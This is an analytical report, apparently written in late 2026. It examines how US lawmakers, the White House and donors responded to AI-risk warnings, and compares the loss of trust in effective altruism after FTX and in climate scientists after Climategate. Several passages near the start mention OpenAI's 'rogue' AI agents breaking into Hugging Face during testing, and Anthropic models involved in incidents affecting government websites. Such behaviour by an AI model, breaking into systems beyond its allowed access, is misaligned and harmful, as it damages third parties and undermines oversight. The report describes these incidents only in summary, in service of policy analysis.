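On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), a Reuters report, says he accused the company of redacting important details and of recklessly continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behaviour. He sent Altman 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in seven weeks before the inquiry. Hawley said "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted him, and a detailed report by METR and others had come out in the meantime, so the timing does not prove that Coxon's post influenced the inquiry.

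Hawley and Blumenthal also asked congressional leaders for a vote on S.2938, their 2025 bill to create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. In their letter, they argued that rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat to computer networks. Solender (2026) first reported the letter in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, and credited the employees' warnings with reviving interest in several older bills. But senators trying to persuade their colleagues could cite an event that OpenAI itself had admitted.

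The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Its members included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The presence of these other groups makes it harder to dismiss the demand for rules as coming from a single movement.

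### The White House called the warnings a hoax

On 14 September, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reports other posts from that day, in which he described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers, said that the government already had enough power over AI companies, and mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He also warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, which an employee thinking of speaking out could reasonably take as a threat. The posts gave Republican voters a clear signal from their party's leader. Polls later that week found a wide gap between the parties, although the posts may not have caused it.

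David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic". In his view, AI developers are responsible for making sure their technology is safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. The timing is weak evidence for this. Colleagues supported Coxon within hours and Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days later, but people who share a worry often speak up once somebody else has. An orchestrated resignation also would not explain why Coxon gave up his equity.

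The administration did act, though without making anything compulsory. On 29 September, the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves. Trump called it morally binding. Senators Blumenthal and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied on 5 October with a letter about how an earlier plan for binding rules had disappeared. 李, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes their account:

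1. In May 2026, a White House office drafted a rule under which the government would evaluate every frontier model for 60 days. A further 75 days of testing with a limited group of users would follow, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
2. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the administration made the scheme voluntary and narrower.
3. Zuckerberg and Musk reportedly raised concerns with Trump, and the period for testing shrank from 90 days to 30.
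4. Trump signed the result in June as Executive Order 14409.

The two senators based this claim on press reports, and they wanted officials to hand over the drafts and correspondence. If the senators are right, two companies whose leaders asked for binding rules in September had helped defeat such rules in the spring. The executives may have changed their minds after the July break-in, or they may have disliked the details of the draft but not the principle of binding rules.

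### Lawmakers lost patience with the executives

Also on 5 October, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain of an "alarmist approach". Anthropic was about to list on the stock market, and Moreno asked how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that Moreno quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei's own estimate of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Moreno thus used the employees' candid statements against their chief executive, who had told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

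Moreno identified a real tension, but it does not show that Amodei was insincere. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, so a chief executive who believed there was a 25 percent chance of disaster and kept quiet would be behaving worse. Moreno's question is a stronger criticism of Amodei's decision to build the technology than of his honesty in describing it.

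By late October, impatience with AI executives had spread to both parties. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that even officials who favoured AI wanted its executives to talk less about catastrophe. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, told her it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Khanna said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. He had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, so he may have become more willing to regulate, or he may have objected only to that bill. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign against the AI industry's political spending.

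Anthropic had also damaged its standing with officials. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies as soon as it finished its reviews.

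Anthropic had generally opposed overriding state AI laws, but it then circulated a draft safety bill that would have done so. The company said it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed rigorous federal ones. The draft defined a catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths, and SB 53 and other state laws also define catastrophe partly by the number of deaths. One of Anthropic's senior policy officials later retreated from parts of the bill. Government officials who could not tell what Anthropic wanted had some reason to distrust it, whatever they thought about the danger.

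### The Democrats' demands of 25 November

On 24 November, the news site Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. The next day, several senators demanded action (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said people inside the AI companies were "sounding the alarm" and called for safeguards and independent examiners in the companies. Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted Congress to pause the development of advanced AI immediately.

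Kelly treated the employees as credible witnesses and their employers as the problem, as one would expect after insiders break with their companies. Schatz's criticism also applied to his own party, because many Democrats had promised in September to take up AI in 2027.

On 30 November, Amodei published a longer plan that included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block the training or release of a model. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human abilities. In London, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals got "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found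 no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

### Which measures became law

| US measure | Main backers | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Wiener | Safety plans and liability for the costliest models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Wiener | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower rules | Law, signed in September 2025 |
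| Ten-year block on state AI laws | House Republicans, Cruz | Stops states from enforcing most AI laws | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley | Protects AI employees who report dangers | Introduced in May 2025, not passed |
| S.2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Federal program to assess and monitor AI | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| Off-switch bill | Lieu, Moran | Human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems | Introduced, not passed |
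| Frontier Act | Trahan, Obernolte | Comprehensive federal regulation | Proposed, not passed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Trump | Voluntary government testing of new models | Signed in June 2026 |
| Senate draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Duty of care, government auditors, limits on state laws | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | Permanent ban and a new federal department for AI | Unveiled in September 2026, not passed |
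| White House accord | Leading AI companies | Voluntary self-policing | Signed in September 2026 |

Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan are House Democrats, and Jay Obernolte is a House Republican. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, worked with Sanders. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that their new department would have a Cabinet seat.

SB 53 is the only statute in the table that took effect, and Newsom signed it in a year without a major governance crisis. The crises of 2026 mostly led lawmakers to return to proposals they already had, as the theory of policy windows would predict. In Washington, this had produced more sponsors, letters and speeches by early December, but no binding rule. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

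Congress could have failed to pass a law even if its members believed the warnings. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked the Associated Press whether Congress had balanced or even passed a budget, and why anyone expected it to deal with AI. In 2024, Schumer's working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, mostly to promote the technology, but little came of it. A majority convinced by Coxon would also have had to overcome a president who seemed unwilling to sign new rules.

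### Are the warnings honest or self-interested?

In November, Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to regulate in its favour. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can absorb but a small firm adapting a model for a few business customers cannot. Carney (2026) went further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that the companies had no need to capture these rules because they had created them.

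The sceptics' best argument is that Amodei could sincerely fear extinction and still propose rules that happen to protect Anthropic's position. But lawmakers can limit this problem by exempting small firms. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Terry describes Amodei's plan as applying to frontier companies. Risk advocates reply that exemptions are dangerous too, since anyone can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

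The administration's two criticisms also conflict. Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive the AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and found it suspicious that they were asking for it, while Sacks thought the rules would help them. If Trump is right, the executives were arguing against their own interests, and in psychology experiments most listeners have taken that as a sign of honesty.

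Sacks argued in September that companies that think AI development is too fast can slow down without Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). The executives answer that a company that slows down alone will fall behind its rivals, so only a law can make everyone slow down. That reply is fair for a long pause but weaker for a short delay. Amodei seems to have accepted this, since he wrote in November that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by six weeks.

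Wimbish and Dayen (2026), two critics on the left, suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic might really want a slowdown because they were spending their investors' money so quickly. They also warned that Amodei's proposal to let the biggest companies coordinate would create a cartel. They argued that Congress should stop panicking and the government should use existing laws, as California's attorney general did two months later. Existing laws mostly punish a company after it has caused harm, though, so they offer little protection against a disaster that kills everyone.

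Altman's decision not to list OpenAI on the stock market in 2026 could reflect either self-interest or concern about safety. He said listing would be wrong "given everything happening with safety", and giving up a large sale of shares looks like a sacrifice. A critic who thinks the company's finances are weak would say he was avoiding a sale that might have gone badly.

The best case for believing the warnings is that people with different interests agree with them. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) that the warnings had become hard to dismiss once researchers inside the leading laboratories and the chief executives of two of those companies were saying much the same thing as outside experts. Coxon lost his equity by speaking, while Amodei and Altman stood to profit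 from AI. The break-in at Hugging Face then provided an example that did not depend on any of their motives.

Sceptics can answer that these people are less independent than they look. Many have worked at the same few companies and read the same arguments for years, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, but it is still evidence, particularly when some of them suffer for their opinions and others would earn more by keeping quiet.

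Carson's organization also wanted rules that the companies did not control. The coalition's letter asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. A politician who suspects Amodei of self-interest could support those measures without trusting him. Warren and Blumenthal took a similar approach when they asked for the companies' correspondence with the government by 19 October. The executives' private statements about the binding rules of May 2026 would be better evidence of their motives than anything they have published since.

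## What happened to the advocates' money, recruits and positions

Donations, hiring and job applications are usually better evidence of what people think of risk advocates than polls are. Some of these records also start before November 2023, so they can show whether anything changed after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Effective altruism's trouble, though, had started a year earlier.

### The collapse of FTX

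Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he wanted to get rich so he could give the money away, and became one of EA's most famous members. He was also a trustee of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body. Lovely recalls that in April 2018, EA-minded employees of his trading firm tried to force him out for dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They failed, resigned together and warned the centre not to trust him, but he remained a trustee until 2019.

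FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's board fired Altman, so journalists who blamed EA for the firing had a recent scandal to compare it with.

Risk advocates lost money as soon as FTX collapsed. FTX's Future Fund, which supported work on humanity's long-term prospects, opened in February 2022. According to Fortune (2022), it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September. ABI (2023), an association of bankruptcy professionals, reported that it had made 262 grants and investments by June. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes their letter, in which they wrote that the fund would be unable to honour many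 of the grants it had promised. The fund also supported other work, such as vaccine research, so AI projects lost only part of this money.

Most people never connected FTX with EA, because they had not heard of EA. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and put real awareness of EA at 1 to 2 percent. As in earlier polls, many more people claimed to know of EA than could explain it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reported no dramatic rise in awareness in polling between May 2022 and October 2023, so the FTX fraud did not make the movement widely known.

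Between 65 and 70 percent of people who really knew of EA in 2025 viewed it positively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The scandal may explain the gap, but people who had heard of FTX may also follow the news more closely and have read more of the other criticism of EA. These averages cover only people who clearly understood the term, about 1 percent of the sample, so the comparison probably includes fewer than 60 people.

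National samples provide little information about elites, who were more likely to know of both EA and FTX. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 round-up, mentions claims that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, but it had no survey of them. For large donors, it relied on fundraisers' impressions that a couple had become more cautious about funding the movement's growth, a few were giving more to fill the gap, and most had not changed. Fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered.

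### What members did after FTX

The movement's members reacted much more strongly than the public. Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022 and found that about half had new concerns about the movement's leaders, norms and central organizations. More than 30 percent said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Satisfaction with the community fell by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43 percent gave a lower score the second time and 4 percent gave a higher one.

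Members' behaviour changed too. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) collected public figures up to the autumn of 2023:

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to the EA newsletter | Up by 289 a month | Down by 153 a month |
| New pledges to give away a share of income | | About 70% fewer than in 2022 |
| Donors to EA Funds | More than a year earlier in every month since 2017 | About 10% fewer than a year earlier in early 2023, 20% fewer by September |
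| Amount given to EA Funds, January–September | | 23% less than in 2022 |

FTX had also paid for some of the outreach that brought in new people, so disillusionment is not the only explanation. A few measures held up, including attendance at the movement's London conference, which rose in 2023. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, later published figures showing no large effect.

All these figures predate Altman's firing. EA's decline began a year before OpenAI's board acted, though someone who looked only at the movement's membership in 2024 might blame the board.

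Rethink Priorities questioned 398 members again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, weeks after Altman's return. Its *Updates on community health survey results* reports average satisfaction of 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 a year earlier. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13 percent named FTX as a very important reason and 4 percent, about a dozen people, named OpenAI. Recent events come to mind more easily than old ones, so the OpenAI figure was probably at its peak. Members who had already left in disgust were less likely to answer, which would make both figures too low.

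In the same survey, 31 percent of members said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Only 4 percent had stopped working on EA projects altogether.

The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that participation grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025 at every level of involvement, after moderate falls in 2023 and 2024. The centre was measuring its own programmes against its own targets, but it had also reported the falls, which makes the growth figures somewhat more credible.

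### Positions lost and found

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their OpenAI board seats because of the failed intervention. In August 2024 the company appointed a director who worked on AI safety, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, but he came from academic computer science rather than EA.

The people who broke with OpenAI had little trouble finding support elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, to lead similar research. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and had raised $1 billion by September. Investors were evidently willing to trust him after he had helped to fire Altman, though they backed him because he was one of the world's best-known AI researchers, not because of his judgement as a director.

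OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment and AGI readiness teams shows that safety researchers had lost influence there, but some of them continued the same work at a competitor. Counting only OpenAI's teams would therefore make the field look weaker than it was.

The US government hired at least one risk advocate despite controversy over his EA ties. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, partly because of his links to EA. Christiano had run alignment research at OpenAI and puts a substantial probability on an AI catastrophe. In April the Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute anyway. The objections suggest that his EA links hurt his standing with some officials, but not enough to block the appointment. One appointment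 is weak evidence, and yearly staff numbers from the American and British institutes would be more informative.

After the change of government in 2025, the word "safety" became unwelcome in Washington, and the US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its work continued, and in the autumn of 2026 it was helping two federal science agencies run a programme of university research on AI interpretability and control, with awards of about $1.5 million each. In Britain, the renamed AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others.

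### Who pays for work on AI risk

The largest donor throughout has been Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI in 2017. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, estimates how much Coefficient Giving and other donors give. Manifund runs a website for funding such projects and is a small donor itself.

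| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2 million | $4 million |

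With the smaller donors included, the estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because the donors give to one another. The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving is its allocation to all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. By mid-October its public records listed only about $287 million in such grants for 2026, though they left out at least one of $160 million. So giving has risen steeply but may not have tripled.

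The field is still small beside older causes. Coefficient Giving put philanthropic spending on limiting climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023.

The table begins in 2025, so it cannot show whether giving fell after Altman's firing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mostly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has a longer record. Its totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. If the firing had shaken Tallinn's confidence, the total would probably have fallen in 2024, but it rose. The smaller Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 and then almost stopped. Its outgoing managers attributed its closure in August 2026 partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects.

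The rise in 2026 also began too early for that year's most dramatic crises to explain it. A mid-2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, written before Coxon resigned, predicted that Coefficient Giving would more than double its giving and that Macroscopic would more than triple its own. It also reported that the big donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. Increased giving by people who were already convinced is weak evidence that anyone had gained credibility.

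On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's post, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. The next day Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, promised $5 million for safety research. Beckers's foundation had been making grants since 2023, and a €50 million gift usually takes more than six days to plan, so Coxon's post probably affected at most the timing of Beckers's announcement.

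The OpenAI Foundation makes money a less reliable measure of the advocates' standing, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and its budget grows when investors expect the company to do well. *AI safety philanthropic capital* forecasts that most new giving will come from that stake and from the wealth of Anthropic's founders, and that giving will jump in 2028. If so, the more valuable the AI companies become, the more their owners can spend on warning about AI, whether or not anyone finds the warnings more believable. Relying on this money would also give critics a better reason to question the advocates' independence than EA did.

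Some donors have tried to stay independent of AI companies. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said it will by default donate any shares it buys in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that its AI policy grants stay independent of the companies' profits. Donors also worry about their grantees' public conduct. That same month, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over a recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

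### Recruits

Grants to people who want to enter the field are one measure of recruitment. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, all but 27 of them in 2026. Its staff grew from 6 to 20 in six months, and it planned to reach about 50 within another year. When a new programme, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million in the summer of 2026, 581 projects applied and 33 received money.

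Some established organizations grew before the crises of 2026. The safety research institute FAR.AI announced that it had secured over $30 million during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

These numbers show plenty of applicants in 2026 but not what happened in 2024, when the failure at OpenAI might have put people off. Yearly applications to long-running training programmes would be a better measure, if adjusted for the number of places and the pay each programme offered. BlueDot grew partly because Coefficient Giving handed over its own programme for career changers to BlueDot in September 2026.

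### What AI researchers think

The best-known surveys of AI researchers are too early to show the effect of a governance crisis. AI Impacts, a research group, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey took place in October, a month before Altman was fired. AI Impacts sent it to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent on three versions of the question and 10 percent on a fourth. The median has been at least 5 percent in every published survey since 2016.

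The average gives a different impression because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. On the version that Kestin and Soares adapted for their Harvard audience, the mean across 1,321 researchers was 16.2 percent.

Only 15 percent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and critics suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was still 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the charge that activists inflated the result, but it also means that many respondents were guessing quickly about something they had hardly considered.

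*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found, by contrast, that the experts least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Both findings can be true, since someone can think a lot about AI's effects on society without learning the field's technical arguments. The second finding doesn't show that learning the arguments causes worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to study them.

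The 2024 survey is the first in the series that could show an effect of the firing or Leike's resignation. AI Impacts had not published the results when it wrote its *FAQ* in October 2025. Even if the median rose, it would be hard to attribute the increase to a crisis, since AI also improved a great deal between the two surveys.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. More than 1,100 people signed it at first, and the number soon passed 1,300.

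In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the directors. In June 2024, only thirteen current and former employees signed the letter asking for a right to warn the public. Two years later, a request to prepare for a slowdown had about a hundred times as many signatures, so colleagues could hardly dismiss it as a fringe view.

However, the three letters asked for different things. OpenAI's staff in 2023 were defending their jobs and the value of their shares, while the 2026 signatories wanted governments to develop tools that would apply to every company, which did not require anyone to oppose their own employer. Most of the AI companies' many thousands of employees also did not sign. Those who did may have trusted what they saw at work more than anything risk advocates had told them. The 2026 letter is strong evidence that concern about AI risk had become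 respectable inside the companies, but weaker evidence that outside advocates had become respectable there.

### The argument over what went wrong in 2023

EA's members began arguing about their part in the OpenAI affair before it was over. Some thought the mistake was made in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave Altman money and respectability in return for a board seat, without good reason to trust him. Critics said that people in the movement mostly avoided criticising OpenAI in public after that. When the directors suddenly fired Altman, nobody outside had heard a case against him, and the directors did not then make one.

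Others blamed inexperience. Lovely quotes the news site Semafor, which wrote that EA's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Lovely partly agrees, and thinks the movement put too much faith in exceptional individuals and too little in institutions that can survive a bad individual.

One reply was that the directors were in a weak position from the start because all their power came from Altman. He had recruited the staff, chosen or approved most of the board and negotiated with Microsoft, and he could have found $30 million elsewhere. Platformer also argued that the board could not have won a fight with him even if it had explained itself well.

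Lovely replied that EA was taking the blame for a decision that was mostly not its own. Toner and McCauley had deep ties to the movement, but long-standing members did not regard D'Angelo as one of them, and Sutskever merely shared some of its worries about AI. D'Angelo and Sutskever had each co-founded a company worth billions of dollars, so the people who made the decision were not all inexperienced outsiders. Lovely added that Semafor had not disclosed that Bankman-Fried was once its largest outside investor.

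Lovely is right that EA did not control the board. But the vote to fire Altman would have failed if either Toner or McCauley had opposed it, so people from the movement shared responsibility for the firing even if they did not lead it.

The criticism about silence is the strongest. Sutskever's fear of how Altman would respond explains the secrecy before the vote, but not the silence afterwards. The criticism of the 2017 grant is harder to judge, because without the board seat Open Philanthropy would have been free to criticise OpenAI but would have had less chance of restraining it.

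### Distance from EA or progress in AI

Risk advocates had more money, more applicants and more support inside AI companies in 2026 than in 2023. One explanation is that they were no longer tied to the damaged reputation of effective altruism (EA). Nearly a third of surveyed EA members had stopped saying "EA" by the end of 2023, and an engineer or senator worried about AI risk in 2026 could join the cause without any contact with the movement.

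The separation was less complete than the new names suggest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna, and the Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund, still belongs to EA Funds. Neither old name mentioned effective altruism (EA), so replacing them did not remove the label. An opponent can usually link a safety group to EA from its list of donors.

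EA's return to growth in 2025 also counts against the idea that AI risk recovered only by separating from it, because a discredited movement should have kept shrinking. Some of that growth may have come from people who found EA because they were worried about AI.

Progress in AI explains more than the advocates' distance from EA does. It gave employees of the leading companies direct experience of systems that behaved in worrying ways, and it made the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders rich enough to become major donors. It would have done both whatever the advocates called themselves. Distance from EA probably mattered most among people who already had an opinion of the movement, such as congressional staff and officials. Researchers could test this by showing some of these people a proposal under an EA group's name and others the same proposal under the name of an unconnected group.

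## How climate scientists' credibility fared after the 2009 email leak

In November 2009, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and posted more than a thousand emails and other documents from its Climatic Research Unit, which keeps one of the main records of global temperature. Opponents of climate science called the affair "Climategate". The scandal was about the people who had warned of a danger. Pollsters had been asking Americans about global warming for twenty years, so the effect on opinion is easier to measure than for any of the AI crises.

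### What the emails and the glacier error seemed to show

Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012) report in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* that critics took the emails as evidence that scientists had changed their results to make warming look worse, suppressed research they disagreed with, and conspired to delete messages requested under freedom of information law.

In the most notorious email, sent in 1999, unit director Phil Jones told the American climatologist Michael Mann and others that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, but many readers took the phrase as an admission that actual temperatures were falling. Researchers use tree rings to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers. Some northern trees stopped tracking temperature after about 1960, so their rings implied cooling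 while thermometers recorded warming. On a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones had replaced that part of the tree-ring curve with thermometer readings.

A second embarrassment followed on 20 January 2010, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research every few years, withdrew its 2007 claim that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The panel had taken the date from a campaign group's report, and no research supported it. A few months before the withdrawal, the panel's chairman had dismissed an Indian government paper on the glaciers as "voodoo science".

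The leak came at a bad time for the scientists. The House of Representatives had passed a climate bill in June 2009, the Senate was considering one, and governments were about to negotiate a treaty in Copenhagen. Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Phil Jones stepped aside as director of the Climatic Research Unit, where the emails came from, and he and others received death threats.

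### What the inquiries found

At least four inquiries reported in 2010. In March, a House of Commons committee found Jones's scientific reputation intact but criticised the university for helping the unit resist requests for data. In April, a panel under the geologist Lord Oxburgh read eleven of the unit's papers and found no deliberate malpractice, but it was surprised that scientists who relied so heavily on statistics had not worked closely with statisticians. Pennsylvania State University investigated Mann and cleared him.

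Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, led the most thorough inquiry, which reported in July. His team concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty as scientists are not in doubt". They also found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness", and signs that someone had deleted emails to make them unavailable for later requests. They called the 1999 graph misleading because Jones had not explained the substitution.

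Sceptics complained that the University of East Anglia had commissioned and paid for Russell's inquiry, and that Pennsylvania State University had judged its own professor. These complaints are fair, but Russell's team also ran a test that did not depend on anyone's good faith. It downloaded public weather data, wrote its own program in two days and got temperature trends similar to those of the Climatic Research Unit.

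The scientists had been honest about their results but much less forthcoming with people who wanted to check them. That reluctance damaged their credibility, because critics could present every refusal to share data as a sign that the data were wrong.

### How far belief and trust fell

Researchers from Yale and George Mason University surveyed 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and put the same questions to 1,001 adults between 24 December 2009 and 3 January 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 percent, and the share who were somewhat or very worried fell from 63 to 50 percent. Trust in scientists as a source of information about warming fell by nine points, to 74 percent. Far more people still trusted scientists than trusted television weather reporters (56 percent), Barack Obama (51 percent) or the mainstream news media (36 percent).

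Only 29 percent of Americans said they had heard of the emails, and about a quarter of all adults had followed the story even a little. Of those who had followed it, 53 percent said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists, 43 percent said it had made no difference, and 5 percent said they trusted scientists more. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 80 percent of the conservatives who followed the story reported less trust, compared with 9 percent of the liberals.

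About 13 percent of all adults therefore said the leak had lowered their trust. That is enough people to produce a nine-point fall, but the figure comes from asking people whether they had changed their minds, a type of question that Graham and Coppock found unreliable. The two surveys were also about fourteen months apart, and the leak came near the end of that period.

Leiserowitz and colleagues mention in a note that trust in what scientists say about the environment fell 11 percent between two national polls taken two weeks apart in 2009. The polls asked identical questions, but different organizations ran them, which may account for some of the drop.

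Jon Krosnick, a pollster at Stanford University, thought the damage was small. In his polls, the share of Americans who believed the world had been warming fell from 84 percent in 2007 to 80 percent in 2008 and 74 percent in June 2010, according to Inside Climate News' *Multiple Polls Reveal Overwhelming Concern about Global Warming among Americans*. He attributed the decline to people who already distrusted climate scientists and judged by the recent weather instead. "The scientific community is overreacting to these events," he said in a statement quoted by Big Think. He asked whether warming had *probably* happened, whereas the Yale survey offered "don't know" as an answer, which 23 percent chose in January 2010. People with weak doubts could therefore count as believers in his poll but not in Yale's.

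Maibach (2011) found that the leak also undermined belief in global warming among American television meteorologists, and possibly their trust in climate scientists. This may have mattered more than a similar change among ordinary viewers, since more than half of Americans trusted weather reporters on global warming.

### How quickly most people lost interest

William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google search records to measure attention to the scandal. *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) reports that searches for "climategate" halved every six days and fell to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's extramarital affair, which became public at about the same time, faded at the same rate from a much higher peak.

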